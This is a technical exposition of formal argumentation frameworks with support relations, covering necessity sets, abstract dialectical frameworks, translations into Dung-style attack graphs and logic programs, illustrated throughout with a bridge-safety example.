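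However, the definitions do not quite guarantee this result, because they also permit a preferred labelling in which L and S2 are in, C is out, and S1 and S3 are undecided. S2 passes the check because two other members are undecided. The labelling cannot be enlarged, because adding S1 would require S3 to be out, and a weaker argument cannot make S3 out. A modeller can exclude this labelling by requiring, as in Dung's complete labellings, that an undecided argument is neither legally in nor legally out. S1 and S3 have no attackers and are not weakest members, so they are legally in and must be labelled in. S2 is then out.

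The problem applies more to hand-drawn graphs than to the system Cramer and Friese had in mind, which builds every argument from rules. In that system, S1, S3 and L together produce a further argument that S2 is false. If L is stronger than S2, this argument defeats S2 and the unwanted labelling disappears.

The rule-based system also applies preferences earlier, before it labels any arguments. It treats each argument as only as strong as its weakest defeasible rule, and it deletes attacks from weaker arguments on stronger ones. If the load test is less reliable than each of the three subclaims, the system deletes the test's attack on C, and C stands.

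The framework also allows each argument only one supporting set, which rules out separate links from E1 and E2 to S3. This restriction makes sense if a node is a full argument, since an argument reaches its conclusion in one particular way. A modeller whose nodes are claims would have to split S3 into two claims, "cameras will enforce the limit" and "a weigh station will enforce the limit", as with Liverpool's two routes to the title.

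### The error in the earlier proof of closure

Joint support frameworks without preferences come from Cramer and Bhadra (2020), in *Technical Report of "Deductive Joint Support for Rational Unrestricted Rebuttal"*. They turned each framework into an attack-only one with auxiliary arguments and claimed that, for arguments built from rules, the result always satisfied three conditions:

- *closure*: if the premises of a strict rule are accepted, so is its conclusion;
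- *direct consistency*: no two accepted conclusions contradict each other;
- *indirect consistency*: no contradiction follows from the accepted conclusions by strict rules.

Cramer and Friese report that the proof omits the case of strict rules with no premises, so closure can fail. Such a rule states something unconditionally, as an axiom does. Because its supporting set is empty, all its supporters are trivially accepted, and closure requires the conclusion to be accepted too. If the conclusion is out, there is no supporter whose rejection would restore closure. The 2026 system avoids this problem by making arguments that use only strict rules immune to attack and labelling them in from the start.

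Cramer and Friese prove that every framework of their kind has at least one preferred labelling, even with infinitely many arguments. Under preferred semantics, their rule-based system satisfies the three conditions above and two more. *Non-interference* means that adding information about an unrelated subject does not change the original conclusions. *Crash-resistance* means that no body of information can make all unrelated information irrelevant to the conclusions. Cramer and Friese believe their system is the first of its family to satisfy all five conditions under preferred semantics while allowing objections both to the use of a defeasible rule and, without the usual restrictions, to conclusions.

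These results guarantee that the accepted conclusions are consistent with each other, but the rejected subclaim may be the wrong one, because the choice depends entirely on the ranking. Someone who ranks the pier evidence lowest because it has already been disputed will reject S2 regardless of what the load test measured.

### When the subclaims only make the claim plausible

If the three conditions do not entail that the bridge is safe, joint deductive support is unnecessary. L attacks C, C is out, and S1, S2 and S3 stay in, just as they did with the necessity sets.

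This graph also cannot express an objection to the step from the subclaims to C. Suppose a critic objects to that step by pointing out that nobody has checked the deck (K). K does not contradict the subclaims about the steel, the piers or the weight limit. It is also no evidence that the bridge is unsafe, so an attack from K on C would overstate the objection.

A modeller can represent an attack on a claim whose subclaims stand as an attack on the support link between them, as Boella and colleagues do. Villata, Boella and colleagues (2012), in *Modelling defeasible and prioritized support in bipolar argumentation*, considered the absence of such attacks the main drawback of Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex's frameworks. Both papers represent the links with extra arguments, so that Dung's semantics can evaluate attacks on them. Villata and colleagues also show how a context can determine whether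 support or attack prevails.

Each of their links starts from a single argument. To use one for the bridge, let J be the claim that all three subclaims hold, and let J deductively support C. If L attacks C, it also makes a mediated attack on J, so J is out. If K attacks the link, anyone may accept J and reject C, so L no longer counts against J, and the critic has in effect protected the subclaims from the load test.

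But if there has been no load test, K changes nothing, because C has no attacker and stays "in" by default whether or not the link from J survives. An objector who says the case for reopening has a gap would expect C to lose its "in" label, but attacking a deductive link does not remove it.

### Attacks on necessary links

An attack on a necessary link has a different effect. *On the Acceptability Semantics of Argumentation Frameworks with Recursive Attack and Support* (Cohen, Gottifredi et al., 2016) defines a framework in which arguments can attack or support other arguments, attacks and supports at any level. The support is necessary and cannot form cycles. Extensions contain links as well as arguments, and a link that belongs to an extension is active.

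In this framework, the attacks themselves defeat their targets. An attack on an argument also defeats the attacks that argument makes. It defeats anything that needs the argument as well, but only through the support links between them. A set can therefore defend against such an indirect defeat by defeating either the original attack or one of those links.

If Y is withdrawn again, the survey's attack on S2 also defeats C through the link from S2 to C. Let N be the claim that the new deck stands on its own foundations and puts no load on the old piers. N attacks that link, so C no longer needs S2. Leaving aside the other subclaims' supporters, the extension contains X, N, S1, S3 and C, along with the attacks from X and N and the two remaining support links, but not S2.

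N is an argument in favour of reopening the bridge. Cutting a necessary link can only remove a requirement, so it cannot express K's objection that there are too few requirements. Someone who reads "attack on a support link" as an attack on the case for C would expect the opposite effect.

### Adding a subclaim that the others suffice

A simpler way to represent an objection to the step is to write the step down as a fourth subclaim, S4: "if the steel passed inspection, the piers have not moved and the weight limit will be enforced, the bridge can reopen". Safety engineers call a similar premise a side-claim. C then gets a fourth necessity set, {S4}, and K attacks S4 as it would any other claim. K is in, so S4 and C are out, while S1, S2 and S3 stand. As with the diary and the letter, *out* means that the case for C has failed, not that the bridge is unsafe.

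S4 can have attackers, supporters and subclaims of its own. The engineers might rest it on two claims, that the design calculations are correct and that they cover a bridge of this type. A critic who found an arithmetic error would attack the first claim. If an attackable link were used instead of S4, the critic's objection would have to attack or support another link, which few tools for drawing arguments can show.

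S1 to S4 entail C by logic alone, so the argument does not need a fifth subclaim saying that the first four suffice, or a sixth saying that the first five do. A critic can still reject S4, but not the step from all four subclaims to C.

This also changes the load test example. Since {S1, S2, S3, S4} always entails C, the modeller can use joint deductive support from that set without deciding whether the first three subclaims are enough. When L defeats C, at least one of the four must be rejected, and the ranking determines which. If S4 was only a rule of thumb, it ranks lowest, so it falls with C and the original three subclaims stand. If well-tested calculations support S4 and the steel inspection was hurried, S1 is rejected instead. The modeller states how confident the engineers are in the step from the first three subclaims to C, rather than giving a yes-or-no answer on entailment.

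| The critic's point | How the graph shows it | S1, S2 and S3 | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A load test found the bridge unsafe (L) | attack on C, which the subclaims only make plausible | all in | out |
| A load test found the bridge unsafe (L) | attack on C, which the subclaims entail | at least one not accepted | out |
| Nobody has checked the deck (K) | attack on the deductive link from J to C | all in | in unless something attacks it |
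| Nobody has checked the deck (K) | attack on S4, which C needs | all in | out |
| The old piers carry no load (N) | attack on the necessary link from S2 to C | unchanged | no longer depends on S2 |

The fourth row holds only if C needs S4. If the modeller adds S4 only to the set that jointly supports C, then K defeats S4 but C stays in by default, as it does when K attacks the link from J.

S4 belongs to only one case for C. Suppose the bridge could also reopen because engineers had fitted a temporary steel deck with its own certificate. Refuting S4 should not defeat C while that second case stands. Each case therefore needs its own node and sufficiency subclaim, and C needs at least one of the two nodes, just as S3 needs E1 or E2.

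A broad claim like S4 is also open to vague objections. "You may have missed something" applies to almost any list of requirements, and a modeller who accepts it as an attack will never accept C. K is better because the engineers can tell from it what is missing. They can answer it by adding a subclaim that the deck is sound and rewriting S4 to include it. K then no longer attacks S4, but if the new subclaim has a necessity set requiring an inspection, C cannot be accepted until someone has inspected the deck.

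## Writing an acceptance condition for each claim

Necessity sets can express that C needs all three subclaims and that S3 needs cameras or a weigh station. Without extra nodes, they cannot express that a claim needs exactly two approvals out of three, or that one consideration outweighs an objection without refuting it. An *abstract dialectical framework* (ADF) can, because each argument has its own Boolean formula. Brewka and Woltran (2010) introduced the model in *Abstract Dialectical Frameworks* to represent legal standards of proof, such as "beyond reasonable doubt", in a framework like Dung's.

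An ADF is a triple ⟨A, L, Φ⟩, where A is a set of arguments, L is a set of links, and Φ contains one *acceptance condition* φₐ for each argument a. The *parents* of a are the arguments with a link to it, and φₐ is a formula over those parents. The links carry no labels such as "attack" or "support", so φₐ alone determines how each parent affects a.

Dung's framework is the special case in which each formula requires all the attackers to be rejected. If x and y attack a, then φₐ is ¬x ∧ ¬y. An argument without attackers gets the condition ⊤, which is always true. In an ADF the modeller can also give an argument without parents the condition ⊥, which is always false, so an argument need not be accepted merely because nothing attacks it.

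Brewka and Woltran show how this lets each claim have its own default. A person is innocent unless she is a murderer, a killer is a murderer unless she acted in self-defence, and self-defence needs a witness who is not known to be a liar:

- innocent: ¬murderer
- murderer: killer ∧ ¬self-defence
- self-defence: witness ∧ ¬liar

If "killer" and "witness" have the condition ⊤ and "liar" has ⊥, the claim of self-defence is accepted, so she is not a murderer and is innocent. Without the witness, self-defence fails even though nobody has argued against it.

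### Updating the labels in rounds

Brewka, Ellmauthaler and colleagues revised the semantics in 2013, in *Abstract Dialectical Frameworks Revisited*. They use *three-valued interpretations*, which make each argument true, false or unknown, corresponding to the labels in, out and undecided. A *completion* of an interpretation v keeps every in and out label and changes each undecided label to either in or out.

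The operator Γ takes an interpretation v and returns a new one, in which an argument a is:

- *in* if φₐ is true in every completion of v;
- *out* if φₐ is false in every completion of v;
- *undecided* otherwise.

To find the *grounded model*, the modeller starts with every claim labelled undecided and applies Γ until no label changes. Once a claim is labelled in or out, it keeps that label, so the process always ends for a finite framework. A dash in the table means undecided.

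| Node | Acceptance condition | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | ⊤ | in | in | in | in |
| E2 | ⊤ | in | in | in | in |
| Y | ⊤ | in | in | in | in |
| Z | ⊤ | in | in | in | in |
| X | ¬Y | – | out | out | out |
| E1 | ¬Z | – | out | out | out |
| S3 | E1 ∨ E2 | – | in | in | in |
| S2 | ¬X | – | – | in | in |
| C | S1 ∧ S2 ∧ S3 | – | – | – | in |

In round 2, E2 is enough to make S3's condition true, whatever the value of E1. C remains undecided because S2 is still undecided after round 2, so one completion makes C's condition true and another makes it false. C is in after round 4, and a fifth round changes nothing.

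If the engineers withdraw Y, the modeller must also edit any formula that mentions it. Brewka and Woltran treat a deleted parent as out, so the condition of X becomes ⊤. Then X is in after round 1, S2 is out after round 2, and C is out after round 3. If the weigh station closes instead, W has the condition ⊤ and E2 has the condition ¬W. Both means of enforcement are out after round 2, S3 after round 3, and C after round 4. All three verdicts are correct and agree with the necessity sets.

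Checking completions can settle a claim even when its parents are undecided. Suppose an engineer must visit the bridge to stabilise the piers if they have moved, or to supervise the reopening if they have not. The condition for the visit is S2 ∨ ¬S2, which is true in every completion, so the visit is accepted even if the dispute about the piers never ends.

However, the operator treats undecided parents as if they were independent. Suppose the budget covers only one means of enforcement, so E1 has the condition ¬E2 and E2 has ¬E1. The operator still includes the completion in which both are out, although their conditions exclude it, so S3 remains undecided in the grounded model.

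*Analyzing the Computational Complexity of Abstract Dialectical Frameworks via Approximation Fixpoint Theory* (Strass and Wallner, 2015) compares semantics based on this operator, called "ultimate", with an "approximate" family. The approximate operator accepts an argument only once all its parents are decided, so it would leave S3 undecided if the engineers could not settle whether the cameras work, even though the weigh station is enough. The ultimate operator is therefore better for claims with alternative supporters.

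### Complete, preferred and stable models

Brewka and colleagues use the same operator to define the other semantics:

- An interpretation v is *admissible* if Γ(v) keeps all the in and out labels of v.
- It is *complete* if Γ(v) = v. The grounded model is the complete model with the fewest decided labels.
- It is *preferred* if it is admissible and no admissible interpretation keeps its in and out labels and decides more arguments.
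- It is a *two-valued model* if every argument is in or out, and is in exactly when its condition is true.
- It is *stable* if it is a two-valued model and all its accepted arguments have support that does not run in a circle.

If a framework contains only attacks, these definitions give Dung's extensions. Its two-valued models and stable models coincide because there are no support cycles to exclude.

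The preferred semantics solves the budget problem, as it does with necessity sets. But a preferred ADF model maximises decided labels, including out labels, whereas a preferred extension maximises accepted arguments. If the acceptance condition of a is a itself, there are two preferred models, one with a in and one with a out.

Some frameworks have no two-valued model, such as the one for the light show that would overload its own generator.

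### Supporting links, attacking links and complexity

A link from r to a is *supporting* if, whatever the labels of a's other parents, accepting r never changes φₐ from true to false, and *attacking* if accepting r never changes φₐ from false to true. If a link is both, r has no effect on a, and the modeller can delete the link.

A link can also be neither supporting nor attacking. Suppose C needs approval from exactly two of the inspectors P1, P2 and P3. If only P2 has approved, adding P1's approval makes the condition true, but if P2 and P3 have both approved, adding it makes the condition false. An ADF is *bipolar* if every link is supporting, attacking or both, so an ADF with this condition is not bipolar, though one that required at least two approvals could be.

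Brewka and Woltran suggest four general conditions, all of which give bipolar ADFs. With supporters a and b and one attacker x, they are:

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| no attacker | ¬x |
| all supporters and no attacker | a ∧ b ∧ ¬x |
| at least one supporter and no attacker | (a ∨ b) ∧ ¬x |
| more supporters than attackers | (a ∧ b) ∨ ((a ∨ b) ∧ ¬x) |

They also write five legal proof standards as acceptance conditions, after sorting arguments by strength. "Beyond reasonable doubt", for example, requires at least one strong supporting argument and no surviving argument on the other side.

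Bipolarity reduces the number of completions to check. An argument with 20 undecided parents has 1,048,576 possible combinations of labels. If the modeller knows which links support and which attack, they can test whether the argument must be in by checking only the worst case, where every undecided attacker is in and every undecided supporter is out. If the formula is true there, it is true for every other combination. Reversing these labels tests whether the argument must be out. Brewka and Woltran use this idea to prove that the grounded model of a bipolar ADF can be checked in polynomial time, although their published proof swaps the supporters and attackers by mistake.

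When acceptance conditions can be arbitrary formulas, Brewka and colleagues show that checking a proposed grounded model is DP-complete, as hard as checking that one formula is satisfiable and another is valid. Deciding whether an ADF has a two-valued model is NP-complete, as is deciding whether a Dung framework has a stable extension. Deciding whether an ADF has a stable model is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. NP is at the first level of this hierarchy, and most computer scientists believe that each level is harder than the one below.

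Strass and Wallner showed that ADF decision problems are generally one level higher in this hierarchy than their counterparts in Dung's framework. Bipolar ADFs have the same complexity as Dung's frameworks, except for sceptical reasoning under naive semantics, which asks what holds in every maximal conflict-free interpretation. These results assume that the user states the type of each link, which is important because Brewka and Woltran proved that deciding whether an ADF is bipolar is coNP-hard.

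A modeller can avoid that test by writing formulas that combine parents using only "and" and "or", and that negate each parent either everywhere it appears or nowhere. Such a formula is bipolar, and the negation signs show the link types. All the bridge formulas have this form.

### The original treatment of support cycles

Brewka and Woltran's first test for stable models applied only to bipolar ADFs. Given a two-valued model M, it deletes every argument outside M and every attacking link. The remaining links are all supporting, so the reduced framework has a unique smallest model, built up from the arguments that need no support. M is stable if this smallest model contains all of M.

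The diary (a), the letter (b) and the claim that the author never visited Rome (c) have the acceptance conditions b, a and ¬b, respectively. There are two models, {a, b} and {c}. In {a, b}, the diary and the letter depend on each other, so the test has no argument to start from. The smallest model is therefore empty, and {a, b} is not stable. In {c}, the letter is not accepted, so the claim about Rome holds without support from another argument, and {c} is stable.

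Deleting the attacking links can hide a cycle, though, as an example from Brewka and colleagues shows. Suppose a dealer wants to authenticate a painting:

- k: the museum's catalogue lists the painting as a copy (⊤);
- p: the painting is genuine (¬k ∨ g);
- g: the signature is genuine (p).

A genuine signature would outweigh the catalogue, but the only reason to trust the signature is that it is on a genuine painting. Accepting {k, p, g} is therefore circular. The 2010 test removes the catalogue's attack. The painting then needs no support and can itself support the signature, so {k, p, g} passes the test as stable. The 2013 paper calls {k, p, g} the only stable model under the old definition, but {k} also passes.

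The revised test keeps the attacks between accepted arguments. It replaces every rejected argument in the formulas with "false", then computes the grounded model of what remains. A model is stable if every argument it accepts is also accepted in this grounded model. For {k, p, g}, the grounded model accepts the catalogue entry k but leaves p and g undecided, so {k, p, g} fails. For {k}, the grounded model accepts k, so {k} passes. The revised test also works for ADFs that are not bipolar.

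### Polberg's alternatives

The 2013 repair excludes circular support from stable models but not from preferred ones. Polberg objected in 2014 that the operator Γ still lets an argument justify itself, and also lets it defeat itself. Γ confirms the labels for the diary and the letter whether the modeller assumes that both are genuine or that neither is. In the grounded model, both documents and the claim about Rome remain undecided, whereas the framework with necessities accepts the claim.

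Polberg's own semantics select sets of accepted arguments rather than three-valued interpretations, and check how each argument could earn its place. For a given argument, the procedure is:

1. List the smallest sets of parent labels that make its condition true whatever the other parents do. For the painting, these are "k is out" and "g is in".
2. Choose one such set for each argument involved, and look for an order in which every argument comes after the ones it needs. With "k is out", the order p, g works. With "g is in", there is no order, because the signature needs the painting.
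3. Collect the arguments that the choices require to be out. These form the *blocking set*, which here is {k}.

An *acyclic evaluation* is an order together with its blocking set. Accepting any member of the blocking set, or rejecting any member of the order, blocks the evaluation. The catalogue entry is accepted, so it blocks the only acyclic evaluations of the painting and the signature.

Polberg then defines families of semantics with two-letter prefixes. The first letter indicates whether an accepted set may contain circular support, and the second indicates whether it must defend against attackers that have only circular support. The cc- family allows circular support in both accepted sets and attackers, and the aa- family allows it in neither. In both families, a set is admissible only if each member's condition is true given the arguments that the set accepts and rules out. A cc- set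 rules out an argument only if its condition can no longer be true, whereas an aa- set also rules out every argument that has no acyclic evaluation or whose acyclic evaluations are all blocked.

| Semantics | Accepted in the archive example | Accepted in the painting example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | nothing | {k} |
| Preferred, 2013 | {a, b} or {c} | {k, p, g} or {k} |
| Stable, 2010 | {c} | {k, p, g} or {k} |
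| Stable, 2013 | {c} | {k} |
| cc-preferred | {a, b} | {k, p, g} |
| aa-preferred | {c} | {k} |

The aa- family is right for both of these examples, where each claim is supposed to be evidence for the other. The cc- family makes more sense for claims that are merely equivalent, such as statements of the same weight in kilograms and in grams. Polberg showed that the families coincide when support cannot run in a circle, as in the bridge example, so the modeller does not have to choose.

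### Formulas compared with necessity sets

A modeller can turn necessity sets into formulas mechanically. If a has attackers x₁ to xₙ and necessity sets Z₁ to Zₘ, its condition is

¬x₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬xₙ ∧ (some member of Z₁) ∧ … ∧ (some member of Zₘ).

This gives the bridge formulas exactly. Polberg proved in 2016 that the resulting ADF is always bipolar and that its aa-extensions match those of the original framework, provided that no argument both attacks and supports the same argument.

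The proviso is needed because a formula represents only the combined effect of a parent. Suppose b attacks a and is also necessary for a, while a attacks c. The condition of a is b ∧ ¬b, which is never true, so {c} can be accepted in the ADF despite a's attack. In the framework with necessities, a can never be accepted either, but c must still be defended against it, so {c} is not admissible. Routing the support through an extra argument removes this mismatch.

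ADFs can express some relations more directly than necessity sets can. Strass and Wallner adapt an example in which the claim "swim" has the condition ¬rain ∨ hot. Hot weather makes rain irrelevant to the swim without showing that it isn't raining. With necessity sets, an accepted attacker always defeats its target, so the modeller would have to add a claim that the rain would spoil the swim, which attacks "swim" and is attacked by "hot". *Intertranslatability of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Polberg, 2017) gives translations in both directions, so the practical difference is often whether the modeller writes a longer formula or adds more nodes.

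Formulas also avoid unwanted indirect attacks. In the same example, "rain" has the condition clouds ∧ ¬wind. Clouds support rain, and rain attacks swimming, so the general bipolar framework includes a supported attack from clouds on swimming. Brewka and Woltran object that it is perfectly sensible to accept clouds, wind and swimming together, as the ADF does.

An ADF adds no indirect attacks, which is a disadvantage when the modeller wants them. If the load test L defeats C, and C has the condition S1 ∧ S2 ∧ S3 ∧ ¬L, all three subclaims are still accepted. To express that the subclaims jointly entail C, the modeller can add a joint attack on each of them. For example, S1 gets the extra condition ¬(S2 ∧ S3 ∧ L), and S2 and S3 get the corresponding ones. The ADF then has three preferred models, each rejecting one subclaim, as with joint deductive support.

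Formulas are harder to check by eye than explicit relations. Polberg points out that frameworks with explicit relations mark which arguments are supporters and which are attackers, whereas a reader of an ADF has to work this out from the condition. She gives this as one reason why support cycles are harder to find in ADFs.

They also make it easier to write a condition that nobody has argued for. An argument with n parents has 2^(2ⁿ) possible conditions, which is 256 for the three subclaims of C. Only 20 of those never count an accepted subclaim against C, and most of the 20 are still wrong. The formula (S1 ∧ S2) ∨ S3 differs from the correct one by a single connective, but under it the bridge would reopen after the survey had shown that the piers moved. A diagram of the links would look the same for both formulas. Necessity sets can be wrong too, but each one is a separate statement, such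 as "C needs S2", that the engineers can confirm or deny.

Participants cannot attack an acceptance condition inside the framework, because it is not an argument. Anything disputable in a formula should therefore have its own node. For the bridge, this means including a node S4 for the claim that S1, S2 and S3 are enough to establish C, and giving C the condition S1 ∧ S2 ∧ S3 ∧ S4.

Brewka and colleagues see ADFs more as "argumentation middleware", a target for translations from other languages, than as a language for writing down knowledge. That role seems right here. A modeller can record requirements and alternatives as necessity sets, generate the formulas from them, and write a formula by hand only for a relation, such as "exactly two", that would otherwise need awkward extra nodes.

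## Translating support into attacks and computing the result

Acceptance formulas and necessity sets both extend Dung's framework. A modeller who wants to use Dung's theorems and the programs written for his framework unchanged has to turn the support links into attacks instead.

### What an attack-only node can express

In an attack-only graph, an argument is in exactly when all its attackers are out, so its condition cannot directly require that all, or at least one, of a set of arguments be in.

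Attack-only frameworks can represent support, but sometimes only with extra arguments, which is what "cannot represent directly" means. Nouioua and Boutouhami distinguish two cases. If every necessity set has a single member, the secondary and inherited attacks capture all the information, and the graph needs no new arguments. If a set contains alternatives, as S3's does, the original arguments are not enough.

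Extra arguments can be worth adding even where they are not strictly necessary. With secondary attacks, each new objection to S2 requires another attack on C, whereas an extra argument that connects S2 to C stays the same however many objections to S2 are added later.

### Adding a node for each failed requirement

For each necessity set of an argument a, the modeller:

1. adds a new argument, meaning "no member of this set is accepted";
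2. draws an attack from every member of the set to the new argument;
3. draws an attack from the new argument to a.

The necessity sets are then no longer needed. The new argument is out if any member of the set is in, and it is in only when all of them are out. Two layers of "none of these" thus produce "at least one of these", and several new arguments attacking the same argument produce an AND of ORs. In 2020, Alfano and colleagues used the same step to simplify logical rules, replacing "a if (b or c) and (d or e)" with three rules: a holds if neither a₁ nor a₂ does, a₁ holds if neither b nor c does, and a₂ holds if neither d nor e does.

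The bridge example needs four new nodes, one for each necessity set.

| New node | Attackers | Target | All nine claims | Y withdrawn | W added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no-S1 | S1 | C | out | out | out |
| no-S2 | S2 | C | out | in | out |
| no-S3 | S3 | C | out | out | in |
| no-E | E1, E2 | S3 | out | out | in |
| *Resulting label of C* | | | in | out | out |

The nine arguments and three attacks become thirteen arguments and twelve attacks. With all nine claims present, Dung's calculation accepts claims in the same three rounds as the calculation with necessity sets, and all three verdicts on C are correct.

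The match also holds for undecided labels. If no member of a set is labelled in but at least one is undecided, the new node is undecided, so the supported argument cannot be in. If the necessity links contain no cycle, the translated graph has the same complete, grounded, preferred and stable extensions as the original, apart from the new nodes.

A node such as "no-S2" means only that S2 is not accepted. Someone who labels it "the piers have moved" will mistake a missing survey for evidence of damage.

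The same method can give a claim a burden of proof. An empty necessity set produces a new node with no attackers, which is always in, so the claim is out until someone adds a supporter to the set. The method can also require approval from exactly two of three inspectors. The modeller adds three nodes to require at least two approvals, then a fourth node meaning "all three approve", which attacks C. The fourth node needs the attackers no-P1, no-P2 and no-P3, which makes seven new nodes in total.

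Any Boolean condition can be built from "none of these" in this way if every parent is in or out. If a parent is undecided, the translated graph can give a different result from the ADF. For example, an ADF accepts the engineer's visit, whose condition was "S2 or not S2", even while S2 is undecided. In a translated graph, each node takes its label from its own attackers, so the visit stays undecided too.

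### Circular support after translation

The translation fails when claims depend on each other. In the archive example, the diary (a) and the letter (b) depend on each other, and b attacks the claim that the author never visited Rome (c). The translation produces a cycle of attacks: a attacks no-a, no-a attacks b, b attacks no-b, and no-b attacks a.

This ring of four attacks has two stable extensions. One contains a and b, and the other contains no-a, no-b and c. The framework with necessities allows only {c}. Under grounded semantics, everything in the translated graph is undecided, including c, which should be in. Under Dung's rules, the ring is like any other even cycle of attacks and allows a choice between two consistent positions. Nothing in those rules excludes the first position on the grounds that a and b support only each other.

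Circular support is simple to handle under stable semantics. The modeller computes the stable extensions of the translated graph, removes the new nodes, and discards any result that relies on circular support, meaning that its accepted claims do not form a coherent set. The remaining results are exactly the stable extensions of the original framework. If a stable extension leaves a claim out, that claim has either an accepted attacker or a requirement with no accepted member, and this blocks every non-circular case for it. The method does not help with grounded semantics, because there is only one grounded extension and discarding it leaves no result.

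Alfano and colleagues' rewriting step carries the same risk. It replaces "b or c" with a double negation, which is harmless in their 2020 paper only because they assume that supports never form a cycle.

### Turning each complete case into a node

Nouioua and Boutouhami give a translation that is also correct for circular support. Its nodes are *meta-arguments*. A meta-argument for an argument *a* is a smallest coherent set containing *a*, so it is one complete case for *a*, from *a* itself down to arguments that need no support. One meta-argument attacks another if a member of the first attacks a member of the second.

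In the bridge example, S1, S2, E1, E2, X, Y and Z have one meta-argument each. S3 and C have two each, one using the cameras and one using the weigh station, which makes eleven nodes in total. There are seven attacks. The survey, X, attacks S2 and both cases for C. The broken cameras, Z, attack E1 and the camera cases for S3 and C. Y attacks X and defeats it, so the weigh-station case for C survives and C is accepted. The translation is smaller here than the one with failure nodes, and an engineer can see from it which case for reopening the bridge succeeded.

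The diary and the letter belong to no coherent set, so they have no meta-arguments and nothing attacks c. The method also gives the right result in the version where the author's secretary wrote the handwriting sample, because every case for either document relies on the sample.

Nouioua and Boutouhami prove that the meta-arguments contained in any extension of the original framework form an extension of the translated graph. Conversely, the union of the meta-arguments in any extension of the translated graph is an extension of the original framework.

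This translation can make the framework exponentially larger. If a claim has n necessity sets with p alternatives each, the original framework has 1 + pn arguments and the translated one has pⁿ + pn. Giving each requirement its own node keeps the translation into evidential support small, but it does not prevent the growth here, because each meta-argument for the main claim must still include one alternative for every requirement.

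| Representation | Bridge | Ten requirements with two alternatives each | Circular support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity sets | 9 arguments | 21 arguments | excluded |
| Failure nodes | 13 arguments | 31 arguments | can be accepted |
| Meta-arguments | 11 arguments | 1,044 arguments | excluded |
| Logic program | 14 rules | 41 rules | excluded |

Nouioua and Boutouhami leave open whether a more concise translation exists. Failure nodes provide one for frameworks without necessity cycles. In 2024, Alfano and colleagues remarked that any bipolar framework can be converted into an equivalent attack-only one in polynomial time, even with support cycles. But their frameworks have only pairwise links, so each claim has at most one possible case. The conversion they suggest chains rules into arguments, and when a claim has several possible cases, the number of chains can grow as fast as the number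 of meta-arguments.

### Arguments about arguments

Both translations are examples of meta-argumentation, which *Meta-argumentation modelling I* (Boella, Gabbay and colleagues, 2009) describes as applying Dung's theory to itself. A step called *flattening* turns an extended framework into an ordinary attack graph, whose nodes are arguments about the arguments in the extended framework. For example, the node no-S2 is about the status of S2, not about the piers.

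Villata and colleagues apply the approach to attackable support links, arguments with internal structure, and ADFs. The advantage in each case is that Dung's results hold for the flattened graph without new proofs. However, each translation still needs a proof that the flattened graph means the same as the original, and the example of the diary and the letter shows how a plausible flattening can fail to preserve that meaning.

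### Complements of claims

Mumford and colleagues also represent support by attacks alone, but they start from pairs of opposites. In a *complement-based argumentation framework*, a node may have a complement in the graph, such as "it is a vehicle" and "it is not a vehicle". Two nodes are in conflict if at least one attacks the other. The definitions are:

- a is a *necessary* support for b if b is in conflict with the complement of a. If b attacks that complement, b must also be in conflict with every attacker of a.
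- a is a *sufficient* support for b if a is in conflict with the complement of b. If a attacks that complement, a must also be in conflict with every attacker of b.

Being a vehicle is necessary for being a plane, so "it is a plane" conflicts with "it is not a vehicle". The second part of each definition prevents an argument from being accepted without its requirement. Otherwise, "it is a plane" could defeat "it is not a vehicle" and be accepted even when an accepted argument defeats "it is a vehicle".

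When a claim has several premises, Mumford and colleagues add a *collector* node. Each premise is necessary for the collector, and the collector is sufficient for the claim. In the bridge example, the collector would be J, the claim that all three subclaims hold. S1, S2 and S3 would each be necessary for J, and J would be sufficient for C.

A failure node for a single requirement is much like a complement whose attacks run only one way, from S1 to no-S1 and from no-S1 to C. Mumford and colleagues make attacks mutual by default and treat one-way attacks as expressing a preference. In the bridge example, if S1 and its complement attacked each other, grounded semantics would leave both C and the steel inspection undecided, although nobody disputes the inspection. The modeller therefore has to make the attack from S1 one-way.

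They also warn against inferring support from the labels. In the bridge example with all nine claims, every labelling that accepts C also accepts Z, but the broken cameras are not a reason to reopen the bridge. A genuine support relation must still hold when more claims are added.

Most of the formal claims are still conjectures. Mumford and colleagues conjecture that their two definitions produce the indirect attacks that necessary and deductive support require, and that the method works whether or not attacks are mutual. They also suggest that general support cannot be represented coherently in this way, and that a graph of single statements will be easier to compute with than systems that repeat a statement in every argument that uses it. The 2022 paper does not prove these claims or give a formal semantics for the new frameworks. The definitions are useful for checking how a graph expresses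 a requirement, but the failure nodes and meta-arguments are safer for reaching a verdict.

### Writing the framework as a logic program

A logic program is a list of rules, each of which allows a conclusion when its conditions hold. The word "not" in a rule means that the program gives no way to derive what follows. Nouioua and Boutouhami translate a framework with necessities into such a program as follows:

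1. Each necessity set gets a new name, e.
2. For every member x of the set, there is a rule "e if x".
3. Each argument gets one rule. Its conditions are the names of all its necessity sets, and "not b" for every attacker b.

A set with one member needs no separate name, so the bridge example shortens to eleven rules. In the notation of answer-set solvers, where ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and", they are:

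```
c :- s1, s2, s3.
s3 :- enforce.
enforce :- e1.
enforce :- e2.
s2 :- not x.
x :- not y.
e1 :- not z.
s1.
e2.
y.
z.
```

To include the load test L, the modeller adds the line "l." and changes the first rule to "c :- s1, s2, s3, not l." To include the closure of the weigh station, the modeller replaces "e2." with "w." and "e2 :- not w."

A rule, unlike a failure node, keeps its positive conditions positive, so a solver must derive S2 before using it to derive C. The solver therefore derives nothing from the rules "a :- b." and "b :- a.", so the circular case for the diary and the letter fails without a separate check.

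To test for a model, we guess whether each claim is true, false or undefined. We replace each "not b" with the opposite of the guessed value of b, then start with every claim false and apply the simplified rules until nothing changes. The guess is a *partial stable model* if the result equals it. Suppose we guess that the diary and the letter are genuine and the author went to Rome. The rules don't derive that either document is genuine, so the guess fails. If we instead guess that neither document is genuine and c is true, the rule "c :- not b." becomes "c if true", and the result equals the guess.

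Nouioua and Boutouhami relate each argumentation semantics to a kind of model:

| Semantics of the framework | Model of the logic program |
|---|---|
| Complete | partial stable model |
| Grounded | the partial stable model with the fewest true claims |
| Preferred | a partial stable model with a maximal set of true claims |
| Stable | a partial stable model with nothing undefined |

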